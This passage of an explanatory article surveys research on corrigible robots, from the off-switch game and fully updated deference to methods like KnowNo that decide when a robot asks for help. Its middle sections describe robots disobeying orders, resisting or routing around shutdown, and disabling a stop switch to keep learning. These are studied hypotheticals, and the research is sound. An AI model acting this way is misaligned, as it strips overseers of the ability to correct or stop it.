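If the inferring robot has the right model and plans with the average weights under its belief, it does at least as well as the obedient robot in every round, on average. The two do equally well only if the person never gives a wrong order. If a user says "detour" on ten trips past the laptop and then says "straight" by mistake, the obedient robot carries the coffee over the laptop, while the inferring robot takes the detour.

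A robot that infers what a person wants can do better than one that always obeys only by disobeying some orders. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, the inferring robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed an order only when the ordered action was the best one. It eventually gained more with less reliable people, but took longer to learn what they wanted.

These simulations used a simpler robot that keeps only the weights that make the orders most probable. It has two advantages over a robot that keeps a probability for every possible set of weights. It obeys the first order as long as some set of weights would make that order the best choice. It also takes the same actions even if it misjudges how reliable a noisy-rational person is, because this mistake multiplies all its weights by the same factor.

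In the simulations, an inferring robot that lacked features disobeyed more often than it should have, and it could do worse than the robot that followed every order. For example, suppose the coffee robot that considers only path length is 95% sure that the user prefers short paths by one point. At β = 1, an order to take the detour lowers its confidence only to 87%, so it treats the order as a mistake and carries the coffee over the laptop.

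Irrelevant extra features, by contrast, made the robot more obedient, and it still did better than a robot that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few. This seems to conflict with Tien and colleagues' finding that irrelevant information made learned rewards worse. The results may differ because features varied independently in Milli and colleagues' simulations, which left the robot few chance correlations to learn.

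Milli and colleagues also tested a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether it would have followed each one had it come first. A robot with the right features would nearly always have followed them, so if the robot finds that it often would have disobeyed, its model is probably wrong and it stays obedient. This check improved the results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise. The tests used simulated people who gave noisy-rational orders in unrelated rounds, so they don't show how well the check would work with a real user. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

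### When the robot has nothing left to learn

In the coffee example, a reliable answer is worth 7 points when the robot is 70% sure, 2 points at 95% and nothing at 100%. The incentive to defer disappears as the robot becomes confident. This is the basis of an objection called the problem of fully updated deference, which is covered on the page *updated deference*.

In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot that can learn in other ways could avoid the stop, keep learning from people, and then pursue the objective it has inferred. If it expects to learn that objective well, this plan may score higher than letting people switch it off, so the robot may resist a stop while it is still uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves this out, and note that such a robot might disable its switch, learn what it needs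 and then decide.

Making the robot believe that it can't learn its objective by watching people is a possible remedy, but this would also leave it with no reason to let a person switch it off, because the robot would treat that decision as uninformative too.

If a robot is confident in the right objective, it does little harm by resisting a person who tries to stop it, since stopping it would have been a mistake. The dispute is about robots that become confident in the wrong objective. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes an exchange on this between Stuart Russell, who helped develop the off-switch result, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, the research institute that raised the objection.

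Russell replies that a system which starts with a broad prior and updates it gradually should not become certain of a terrible objective unless the prior gave the true objective a probability of zero. He adds that "keep observing" is also an action that people may object to, for example if the machine is blocking a railway line. Unless observing is guaranteed to be harmless, the machine still has a reason to let people decide.

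Yudkowsky answers that the system can stop learning without becoming certain. It stops when it expects no more useful evidence, and then acts on the average of the objectives it still considers possible. He thinks any learning rule people can write down today would lead to an average far from what they value. According to the essay, the central question is whether the system could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct.

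Experiments with robots support part of Yudkowsky's premise. A broad prior helps only if it includes the features that matter, and Bobu and colleagues' arm could become confident of the wrong objective when one was missing. But these robots had no way to resist being stopped, and the coffee arm can't disable its stop button either. The objection is stronger for a system that can plan around human intervention.

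### When the robot's model is wrong

A robot that is uncertain about what people want can still ignore them if the possibilities it considers don't include the true one. If the coffee robot gives zero probability to its user being careful, Bayes' rule keeps that probability at zero no matter how many times the user answers a question, pushes the robot or stops it.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a single sign error can have the same effect. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 point and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the person knows whether θ is 0 or 1, and both are equally likely. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, the robot's code has a plus where the minus should be, so the robot calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so no order changes its choice, and a command to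 shut down along the way doesn't stop it. In half of these cases, the person loses 50 points. This lowers the average by 2.5 points per game, which is more than the person can gain from all the other cases.

A hard-coded stop works better here. The person orders the safe action and shuts the robot down if it takes the risky one, and the average score is 0.9 points. But if the faulty robot can reach its goal by a route where the stop command doesn't work, it takes that route and the losses return.

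Carey also considers changing the reward for being shut down. If this reward is large, the robot accepts being shut down but also seeks it when working properly. If the reward exactly replaces what the robot expected to receive after reaching the button, the robot has no reason to avoid the button, unless avoiding it brings some small benefit, such as spare parts. Carey concludes that making shutdown depend on one small, verified piece of code is safer than making it depend on a flawless prior and reward function.

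One reply to such cases is that a robot should sometimes overrule a person who is likely to be wrong, as in the toddler example. Neth agrees that this can be reasonable when the robot's prior is reasonable. But writing the right prior may be as hard as writing the right reward function, and making the robot uncertain about its objective was supposed to avoid that difficulty.

Neth adds that real machines can only approximate Bayes' rule, and that a machine that assigns any probability to updating incorrectly can have reason to refuse free information. Strong assumptions make it possible to prove that robots will defer, but they may not describe real machines, and weaker assumptions don't guarantee much.

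### When the robot knows something the person does not

The off-switch result also assumes that the person knows everything relevant to the decision. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, remove this assumption but keep a perfectly rational person and a machine with the same goal. In their example, an assistant has a piece of code for deleting files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely:

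| User's system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from being asked. A user with version 1.0 should refuse, because running the code is worth −1 on average, and a user with version 2.0 should agree, because it is worth +2. The average payoff over both users is 1.

The two players do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The user then knows that any question is about new code, and lets it run only on version 2.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. Always deferring is therefore not the best strategy, even though both players want the same thing and neither makes mistakes.

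The assistant could fix this by telling the user which code it has. The user could then approve exactly the two good combinations, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that can communicate everything it observes can always defer without losing anything. But giving the assistant only a few more possible messages, or giving the user more information, can make the assistant defer less often under the best joint strategy.

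In a second version of the game, the assistant asks about both kinds of code when the user sees only the first digit of the version number, but about only one kind when the user sees the full number. The average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33 when the user sees the full number, so deferring less often does not always leave people worse off. These results describe single decisions in which asking does not lower the payoff, and they assume that both players know each other's strategy. But some of the surprising effects remain when the user ignores what the assistant's question reveals.

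### Accepting a stop without being uncertain

Much of the theory from 2025 and 2026 looks for ways to make machines accept being stopped without relying on uncertainty about what people want. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result applies only to a machine that is already trying to serve a person, which is hard to achieve. It offers a way to change any goal so that a machine pursuing it accepts shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five standard requirements for such machines across a broad class of problems. The requirements include obeying a stop command and not interfering with the stop button. The paper proposes ranking separate objectives in strict order of priority instead.

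*The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that most AI agents will treat their goals as settled, so the off-switch argument would not apply to them. It also acknowledges a rival view that training could make deference a stable habit by rewarding it. Neither view follows from the off-switch mathematics, which describes what a machine should do given its beliefs, not which beliefs training will produce.

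*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions whether a machine should respond to every stop in the same way. If the user presses stop while the coffee arm is holding a full cup above the laptop, cutting power to the joints could cause the spill the user wanted to prevent. The arm also needs to know how to stop safely in that position.

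## Is asking a person part of grounded reasoning?

A robot sometimes can't get a fact it needs without asking a person, just as it can't see what is behind a box without looking there. Stopping to ask therefore doesn't necessarily mean the robot has given up on working out the answer. Whether asking counts as part of its reasoning depends on what that reasoning should be based on.

*Grounded reasoning* uses facts about the particular scene and person as well as what is usually true. The coffee arm might avoid the laptop because liquids damage electronics, which is common sense that applies to almost any laptop. Its reasoning is grounded if it also considers that this cup has a lid and that this user is in a hurry, since either fact might change the route.

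Roboticists also use "grounding" for linking words to objects, such as matching "the laptop" to the right part of a camera image. A robot can do this perfectly and still not know whether the cup may pass over the laptop. Adding common sense doesn't always help. *TIDEE* (2022) describes a simulated robot that finds misplaced objects in homes it has never seen and returns them to their usual places. If someone keeps the television remote in the kitchen on purpose, a robot that follows this rule will keep taking it back to the living room.

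### Looking and asking

The argument that asking belongs to grounded reasoning has four premises:

1. The right action depends on facts about this scene and on what this person wants.
2. The robot can neither see some of these facts nor infer them from what is usual.
3. The person can supply them.
4. If the robot guesses instead, its plan rests on a premise that nothing supports.

When a wrong guess would be worse than the trouble of asking, the robot should ask. Asking is then a step in its reasoning, just as looking behind an obstacle would be.

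In work on "grounded commonsense reasoning" presented at a robotics conference in 2024, Minae Kwon and colleagues tested whether a tidying robot does better when it takes a closer look at objects. Their example is a Lego sports car on a desk. A person would know not to take apart an elaborate model, but a robot that sees only part of the car can't tell whether it is that or something a toddler put together. In their method, a language model identifies what information is missing about an object, the robot takes a closer look, and a vision-language model supplies the information from the new image. The language model then chooses what to do. On images of 70 real surfaces that needed cleaning, this improved results by an average of 12.9% over methods that did not look again. On two surfaces prepared for a real robot, the average improvement was 15%.

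These gains came from facts a camera can observe. (KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask for help, instead assumes its text description of the scene is already complete.) A closer look can show that the car is an elaborate model, but not that its owner is tired of it and wants the bricks back.

Looking and asking can also compete to fill the same gap. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study software agents that can search past records for a missing requirement or ask the person they work for. Suppose the answer is in the records with probability p, and each search finds it with probability α if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

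q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ).

With p and α both at 0.5, this chance starts at 25% and falls to 17% after one failure and 10% after two, so each failure strengthens the case for asking. An agent with other work to do can benefit from asking early, because it can keep working while it waits for the reply. The coffee arm could likewise ask about the laptop while the cup is still filling. The model assumes that answers are always correct, but people sometimes answer wrongly.

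### Can the robot work out what the person wants?

*When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) sorts the questions that a robot should decline to answer based only on what it has seen. Some would require it to open a drawer, some concern an object that is hidden or too small to make out, and some depend on a person's preferences. The robot can resolve some of these by looking more closely or handling things, but it can't see what someone prefers from any camera angle.

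A robot may be able to predict what a person wants without asking. Large models have learned a lot about what people commonly want, which is how FLEX could extend a correction about laptops to other electronics. A robot can also watch the person. When a request is ambiguous, the robot in *PARAssist* (2026) uses the person's recent actions to infer what help they would like.

Prediction works much less well when people's tastes differ. In *ADAPT* (2025), a language model prepares meals in a text-based simulation for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) used the same benchmark to test REVOIR, which asks a question only if the answer should improve the result by more than the penalty for asking. All the planners below used the same language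 model, and the figures are for simulated users whose preferences were not in the training data or examples.

| Planner | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Asks before every action | 50.8% | 22 |
| REVOIR | 49.5% | about 2 |
| REVOIR, shown other users' preferences | 56.0% | about 2 |
| Knows the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

Even the planner that knew the preferences made cooking mistakes, such as forgetting to butter the toast. Not knowing them lowered the score by another 37 percentage points, and asking before every action recovered 22 of those points. REVOIR also did better when it saw what other users wanted, so a robot can benefit from combining general knowledge about people with questions to the person it is helping. But the benchmark's users have different preferences by design, and the language model dates from 2024. In a home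 where people want the usual things, a current model would probably guess better. The results show that some wishes are hard to predict, but they don't measure how common such wishes are.

The planner that asked before every action also wasted questions on facts it could have checked by looking at the scene, such as whether the stove was on medium heat.

### Is a guess unsupported?

The premise that a guess has no support is too strong. If 95% of people want coffee kept away from their laptops, that is evidence about this user too, although it isn't specific to them. A robot that is 95% sure can sometimes reasonably act without asking, as the earlier calculations showed.

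A guess becomes a problem when the robot treats it as something it has learned about the person. To prevent this, *EgoAsk* (2026), a system for teaching household robots about someone's belongings, instructs its language model not to conclude that people own an object just because they handled it, and not to turn a habit into a restriction. The model's questions must not presuppose the user's preferences or suggest an answer that the user hasn't confirmed.

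It is easier to defend the weaker premise that the robot should keep track of which of its beliefs come from this person and which come from people in general. A robot that does this has a reason to ask a question whenever this person might differ from most people in a way that would change the plan.

### Do people know the answer?

The argument also assumes that people can say what they want. ADAPT's simulated users always can, because each has a written list of preferences. Real people are less reliable. The drivers in Basu and colleagues' simulator were often wrong about which driving style was their own, so if asked about it, they could have given a confident but misleading answer.

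Others may have no answer until someone asks. The owner of the Lego car may never have considered whether it should stay on the desk, and may decide on the spot. In that case the robot has let the owner make a decision rather than discovered an existing preference. The answer is still a better basis for its plan than a guess, because the car belongs to the owner. But the robot should be careful about applying the answer to other days and other objects, because a different wording might have produced a different answer. In Merker and colleagues' first study, the robot's wording misled some of the people.

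### When a cautious default is enough

A robot can avoid many questions by choosing an option that is acceptable whatever the person wants. At the coffee table, the detour scores −1 for both the careful and the hurried user. If the two are equally likely and the robot gets a reliable answer, it can take the detour for the careful user and the straight path for the hurried one, which averages −0.5. Asking therefore raises the average score by half a point. If the interruption lowers the score by more than that, the robot should take the detour without asking.

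Caution has a bigger downside when the safe option means not doing the job, as when boxes block the detour. A tidying robot that doesn't move anything it is unsure about will damage nothing, but it may not tidy much.

The robot can also act first and let the person correct it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this with ambiguous questions put to a language model. In one version, a simulated user could correct a wrong answer, while in the other the first answer was final. With the smallest model they tested, REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total when the user could correct it, because a correction often provided as much information as an answer to a question would have. The alternatives they compared needed more. Acting first works when mistakes are easy to undo. A person can correct a sentence, but a correction comes too late once a robot has spilled coffee on a keyboard.

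Defaults and corrections show that a robot can reason well without asking, but deciding whether a question is worth asking is still part of its reasoning. REVOIR decides by simulating the answers a user might give and how each would change its next action. Longer reasoning alone did not have the same effect. With its reasoning effort set above "low", GPT-5.4-mini asked for very few clarifications, and its answers did not consistently improve. The researchers found similar trends in other reasoning models, and suggest that the models use the extra effort to write a better answer instead of identifying what information is missing.

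### When the instruction contradicts the scene

A robot can ask about a false premise only if it notices that something is wrong. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested whether eight VLAs change their behaviour when an instruction no longer makes sense. It used 1,413 conflicting versions of 40 simulated tasks from LIBERO, a common benchmark for robot arms. Some instructions contradicted themselves, and others named an object that wasn't there, described an object's position wrongly or asked for something physically impossible.

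The team compared each run with one in which the same model received the original, valid instruction from the same starting position. Suppose the original task is to put a bowl on a plate, and the new instruction names an object that isn't in the scene. If the robot puts the bowl on the plate anyway, it counts as completing the original task. The table shows four of the eight models. For runs in which the model could do the valid task but did not complete it with the new instruction, the last column shows how far the arm still moved towards the original object, as a share of its usual approach.

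| Model | Success with valid instruction | Original task completed despite conflict | Approach to original object in failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 78.7% | 22.5% | 68.7% |
| π0-FAST | 83.4% | 44.8% | 74.1% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 92.1% | 63.2% | 67.7% |
| π0.5 | 94.5% | 77.2% | 58.6% |

π0.5 completed the original task in 93.8% of runs when the instruction contradicted itself, almost as often as when the instruction was valid (95.0%). The eight models still completed the original task 64.3% of the time on average when the instruction named a missing object.

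OpenVLA's arm usually set off towards the original object and failed later, which Hou and colleagues call *failed persistence*. Its low completion rate therefore shouldn't be mistaken for sensible refusal. Across the eight models, the arm's movements in such failed runs shrank by only 13–37% on average. Not every failure fits the pattern, but counting failures alone would make these robots seem more responsive to conflicts than they are.

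Telling the models to check the instruction first did not reliably help. With this prompt, π0-FAST completed the original task 20.8 percentage points less often under conflict, but its success with valid instructions also fell, by 38.8 points, so the prompt had disrupted its behaviour in general. None of the eight models changed in the intended direction on all four measures of how the arm moved.

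The test gave the models no standard way to refuse or ask in words, so it measures whether they stop, not whether they would ask a good question. The team also used versions of the models prepared for LIBERO, which may have learned to carry out LIBERO's tasks while largely ignoring the wording of the instructions. A system that checks the instruction with a separate language model before moving could behave differently.

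### Asking in advance when to ask

A robot can ask a person what it should do ("May I carry coffee over your laptop?") or who should decide ("Do you want me to check with you before I carry anything over electronics?"). The robot can't infer the answer to the second question from the answer to the first, since someone may be happy for it to choose the route but want a say before it throws anything away. From the second answer, the robot also learns how much the person minds interruptions, which is usually treated as known when calculating a question's value.

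Few studies elicit or learn these boundaries, and most that do involve software agents or simulated robots. None of the studies described here asked people when a household robot should consult them and then tested a physical robot on their answers. Some home robots interview people in advance, as in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026), but the resulting rules concern the task itself, such as always serving drinks cold.

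The idea is at least 25 years old. In *Directing Agent Communities*, Myers and Morley (2001) let a supervisor write rules for a team of simulated trucks and helicopters gathering information after a hurricane. A permission rule might require an agent to get approval before abandoning a high-priority survey, and a consultation rule might leave the choice of a base to the supervisor. Otherwise the agents acted on their own. Myers and Morley did not study whether people could write good rules.

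A robot can also learn the boundary from experience. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) gives it four levels of autonomy: a person does the task, approves each action first, watches and can step in, or is not involved. The robot learns how often people approve, refuse or override its actions in each situation, and picks the level with the lowest total cost, including the person's effort. This treats steady approval as a reason to stop asking, although someone who always says yes may still want to be asked. The robot does need permission before trying a level of autonomy it isn't yet allowed to use, which partly addresses this problem. The method was designed to learn what the robot can do reliably, not which decisions a person wants to keep. A follow-up, *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020), still assumes a single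 human authority and leaves separate profiles for different people to future work.

The most direct test, in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), used a software assistant. Before a simulated day of errands, 35 people who did not work in software each set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and 16 people chose it for all four.

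Those answers suggest that people want a say in many decisions, but having a say did not make them stricter. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had set rules approved 67% of these actions when the assistant asked about them, compared with 40% in a group that was asked about every action. The rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11, but did not significantly reduce the total time people spent, including setup. Some of the extra approvals may have been careless, and others may have reflected wishes that people formed when asked. The groups were not fully randomised, because Yan later recruited more people only for the group that set rules.

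Four broad categories may be too coarse for rules that people are willing to commit to. In interviews and a survey of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that permission decisions depended on the action's scope and risk, the task and the environment, and that people also cared whether they could undo the action. Risk also mattered with household robots. In *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), people tended to prefer autonomous or pre-programmed robots for low-risk tasks, but overwhelmingly wanted to control the robot themselves when it fetched medication or made a snack for a child with allergies.

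In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues asked 289 US adults about 45 possible uses of AI agents, nine per person. People were more willing to delegate communication and travel than health or professional tasks. Those open to some automation also described how the AI should work. Of their answers, 66% described help or collaboration, 48% described the AI carrying out the task, and some described both. Only 8.8% explicitly included a right for the person to review, approve or make the final decision. This seems to conflict with Yan's finding that participants usually chose "ask", but Yan offered that option directly, while Wheeler and colleagues left people to bring it up themselves.

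Both studies used imagined situations. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) cautions that stated preferences about delegation may not match what people do during a task. So if a robot asks someone in advance when to consult them, it should treat the answer as a starting point and let them change it once they see how often it asks.

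## Detecting the moment to ask for help

The rules for when to ask assume that the robot's chance of being wrong is known. A real robot has to estimate that chance, and it can be wrong about several things. Suppose someone tells the coffee arm to bring the cup. If there are two cups on the table, the robot may not know which one the person means. If something blocks part of its view, it may not know whether the flat grey object in its path is a laptop or a tray. And if it has a poor grip on the handle, it may drop the cup even if it has chosen the right cup and the right route.

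The right remedy depends on the robot's problem. If it doesn't know which cup a person wants, the person can answer in one word. If it can't identify a grey object, looking from another angle may be enough. If it has a bad grip, someone may need to take over the arm. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) therefore treats ambiguous commands separately from uncertainty caused by a partial view. *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) separately estimates whether the instruction is clear and whether the robot is likely to succeed. Many other methods produce a single number, which a robot can use to decide whether to ask but not what to ask about.

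### Why a model's own confidence is a poor trigger

An obvious trigger for asking for help is a low probability from the language model for its own plan, but that probability also depends on the plan's length and wording. The model writes the plan in tokens (words or parts of words), and the probability of the whole plan is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Long plans therefore get low probabilities even when they are good. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a plan of 10 tokens has a probability of 0.35 and one of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.12. The model also divides its probability among different wordings of the same plan, so a plan may get a low probability only because there are many ways to phrase it.

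Both problems disappear if the model picks from a lettered list, because every answer is then a single token. The scores can still be wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-3.5 was biased towards options D and E and against A and B.

Newer models have not solved the problem of knowing when to ask for help. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested models on instructions to place a piece that could be confused with others. GPT-5.5 asked for clarification too rarely for the test to show whether it asked at the right moments. The uncertainty that models expressed when prompted also did not cleanly separate their wrong placements from their right ones.

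### KnowNo: calibrating the threshold

KnowNo, the method that Ren and colleagues developed, works even if the scores are poor. It uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of options containing the right one at a chosen rate. It has five steps:

1. **Generate.** A language model reads a description of the scene and the instruction, and writes four different next steps. A program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here".
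2. **Score.** The model sees the options as a lettered list and gives each letter a probability.
3. **Calibrate.** Before the robot is put to use, its developers run the first two steps on 400 example scenes, mark the right option in each and use the scores to set a threshold.
4. **Filter.** In a new scene, the robot keeps every option that scores at or above the threshold.
5. **Act or ask.** If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

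Suppose a person tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The robot keeps only the options that score above a threshold of 0.30. If the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, it keeps both and asks which one to use. If they score 0.75 and 0.20, it keeps only the plastic bowl and uses it without asking.

The threshold depends on how often the right option must pass the filter. For a target of 85%, the developers sort the 400 scores of the right options from highest to lowest and take the 341st (0.85 × 401, rounded up). If the new scene comes from the same source as the 400, its right option is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 401. The chance that it scores at least as high as the 341st is then at least 341/401, or just over 85%. Ren and colleagues set the threshold slightly more cautiously because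 any one set of 400 scenes may happen to be easy.

This argument holds even for a poor model. If a model gives right options low scores, the threshold drops, more options pass it and the robot asks more often. In a kitchen task with an 85% target, the robot needed help in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM 2 and in 86% with GPT-3.5.

If a task had three steps and each independently kept the right option 85% of the time, all three would keep it only 61% of the time. For tasks with several steps, KnowNo therefore takes the lowest score the right option received at any step of each calibration task, and sets the threshold from those scores.

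### What the guarantee assumes

The target holds only if new scenes resemble the calibration scenes, the description of the scene is complete, the arm can carry out the plan, and the person answers correctly. If the robot asks in 60% of tasks and the person picks the wrong option one time in ten, success can fall by 6 percentage points. Useless answers reduce success far more. On ten ambiguous tasks, the planner in *OntoPlan* (2026) reached the goal eight times when users answered its questions, and once when it received a fixed automatic reply.

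The hardware results are now mainly of historical interest. A UR5 arm sorted toy food to suit a simulated person's tastes, but the prompt included only some of them. The target success rate was 75%. The baseline in the table used the same scores without conformal prediction, and the team tuned it to make as many planning errors as KnowNo.

| Method | Tasks completed | Steps with help | Trials with help |
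|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Uncalibrated baseline | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| No help | 38% | 0% | 0% |

Help nearly doubled the success rate, and calibration cut the number of requests by about a fifth. But the robot finished only 8% of trials without help. The instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so a robot given clearer ones would ask less often.

### Reasoning before scoring

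*Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) counts two kinds of error, because a robot can meet any target by asking about everything. A robot *over-asks* when it is uncertain although the instruction is clear, and *over-steps* when it is certain but wrong.

The method has the language model reason about an instruction before scoring the options. To prepare, the model sees example tasks with their valid options and writes an explanation of why those options are valid. When a new instruction arrives, the robot adds the three most similar examples to the prompt. It can then apply conformal prediction or let the model name the valid options. The table shows results with GPT-4 Turbo on household tasks that involved safety. Success means that the robot's set of options included what the user wanted.

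| Method | Success | Over-asks, of clear tasks | Over-steps, of cases where it was certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| Introspective, conformal | 87.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Introspective, direct answer | 96.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

KnowNo came within half a percentage point of its 85% target, yet more than a third of its confident choices were wrong. The 85% guarantee is an average over all tasks, including those where the robot asks for help, so it greatly overstates how reliable the robot was when it acted alone.

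The direct answers were better on every measure but came without a guarantee. The conformal version may have lagged partly because it assumes a single right option, whereas an ambiguous instruction can have several. The method also can't distinguish between sources of uncertainty, which its developers consider a concern for safety-critical uses.

Later work often trains or prompts a model to ask directly. *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025) trained a planner with 2 billion parameters to resolve ambiguous instructions through dialogue. The planner matched a model 36 times its size that was prompted to look for ambiguity and ask. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) stays closer to KnowNo. Its model assigns probabilities to the robot's available behaviours and, if the instruction is ambiguous, writes a question that presents the options.

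### Unfamiliar and risky moments

A robot with clear instructions can still need help, for example when it is about to lose its grip. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) lets a robot hand over control for either of two reasons.

The first is *novelty*. The robot trains several policies on different random samples of the demonstrations. The actions they output tend to vary more in situations with few examples, so the variance measures how unfamiliar a situation is.

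The second is *risk*, which is 1 minus a learned estimate of the chance of finishing the task from the current situation, with later success counting for less. A familiar situation can still be risky. The coffee arm may have passed between the laptop and a lamp many times, but the gap leaves little room for error. The robot relies on the risk estimate only in familiar situations, because the estimate is learned from data.

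The person sets the thresholds by choosing how often the robot may interrupt. If the limit is 1%, each threshold is the level that only 1% of the robot's past situations exceeded. When the robot asks for help, the person takes control until the robot's proposed actions match theirs and the risk has fallen below its usual level. The robot also learns from what the person did.

In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. The table shows its success after training, first alone and then with help available.

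| Method | Alone | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Both triggers | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| Risk only | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 |
| Novelty only | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 |
| Person decides when to step in | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

The robot with both triggers learned more than the one whose supervisor chose when to step in, but it used about twice as many human actions per training attempt. When a physical robot threaded a cable around pegs without help, the results were close: it succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts with both triggers and 10 of 15 with the supervisor's choices.

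The benefit was clearer when ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks per session, compared with 5.1 for the best alternatives. A budget is convenient for a busy supervisor, but it doesn't limit failures, and 1% may be far too little help if the arm moves to a harder kitchen.

### Reading a VLA's uncertainty

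KnowNo needs a short list of options, but a VLA produces motor commands. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) looked for warning signs in π0-FAST, a VLA that outputs movements as a series of tokens.

For each token, INSIGHT records four numbers: how spread out the model's probabilities were, how unlikely the chosen token was, and two estimates meant to separate ambiguity in the data from gaps in the model's knowledge. A small neural network processes these numbers in order and predicts whether the robot needs help at that step. For the main version, an expert labelled every step by whether the action helped the task along.

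Karli and colleagues compared this with conformal prediction, which they applied to a single uncertainty score per step and set to miss at most 20% of the steps that needed help. The table converts their reported averages for a real arm into approximate counts per 100 steps. In the unfamiliar scenes, objects were in new positions or new to the robot.

| Scenes | Steps needing help | Method | Missed | Needless requests |
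|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 27 | INSIGHT | 6 | 5 |
| Familiar | 27 | Conformal, one score | 5 | 47 |
| Unfamiliar | 43 | INSIGHT | 25 | 7 |
| Unfamiliar | 43 | Conformal, one score | 11 | 39 |

In familiar scenes the conformal method met its guarantee, missing 18% of the steps that needed help. It did so by requesting help at nearly half of all steps, so its overall accuracy was about that of a coin toss. That is a good reason not to use it in this form, but the problem was largely the underlying score, since conformal prediction can only calibrate the score it is given.

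INSIGHT's advantage also depends on the scene. By these counts, the conformal method is better in familiar scenes only if a miss is more than about 42 times as bad as a needless request. In unfamiliar scenes, it is better if a miss is more than 2.3 times as bad, because INSIGHT misses more than half the steps where the robot needs help.

Labelling every step is slow, so the team also trained a version using only labels for whether each attempt had succeeded. It rarely asked for help unnecessarily, but even in familiar scenes it missed about four in five of the steps where it needed help.

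### Calibrating on whole tasks

*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) presents R2-VLA, which trains a network to predict how far a vision-language-action (VLA) model's next action will be from an expert's. If the predicted distance exceeds a calibrated threshold, the expert acts instead.

To choose the threshold for asking for help, researchers run the robot on held-out tasks with each candidate value and count the failures. Suppose the robot may fail at most 20% of the time, and it fails in 10 of 100 runs with one candidate. If the true failure rate were 20%, there would be only a 0.6% chance of 10 or fewer failures, so this result is good evidence that the candidate keeps the rate below the limit. The test becomes stricter as the number of candidates grows. Among the candidates that pass, the robot uses the one that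 makes it ask for help least often.

In simulation with π0-FAST, the average success rate rose from 62.8% without help to 72.0% when the robot got help at 49% of decisions. Asking equally often at random moments gave 65.5%, so the timing mattered. Using the spread of the VLA's own action probabilities to decide when to ask gave 70.2%, with help at 59% of decisions. Across three VLAs and four sets of tasks, the method met its success target in 11 of 12 cases.

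Some of those targets were low. On long tasks, π0-FAST needed help at 66% of decisions to reach a target success rate of 42.7%. The helper was another trained policy, available at every step, but few people would accept a robot that asked them for help at half its decisions. The robot can store the corrections and refer to them later, which reduced its requests over time. But adding corrections changes its behaviour, so Liu and colleagues recalibrate the threshold on fresh tasks each time.

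### Will the help make a difference?

A correct alarm is useless if it comes too late or triggers the wrong response. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) restarted simulated VLA attempts from thousands of saved moments to compare the outcomes of different responses. They also calculated when it is worthwhile to stop an attempt and start again, assuming that a reset costs ten times as much as a typical successful attempt.

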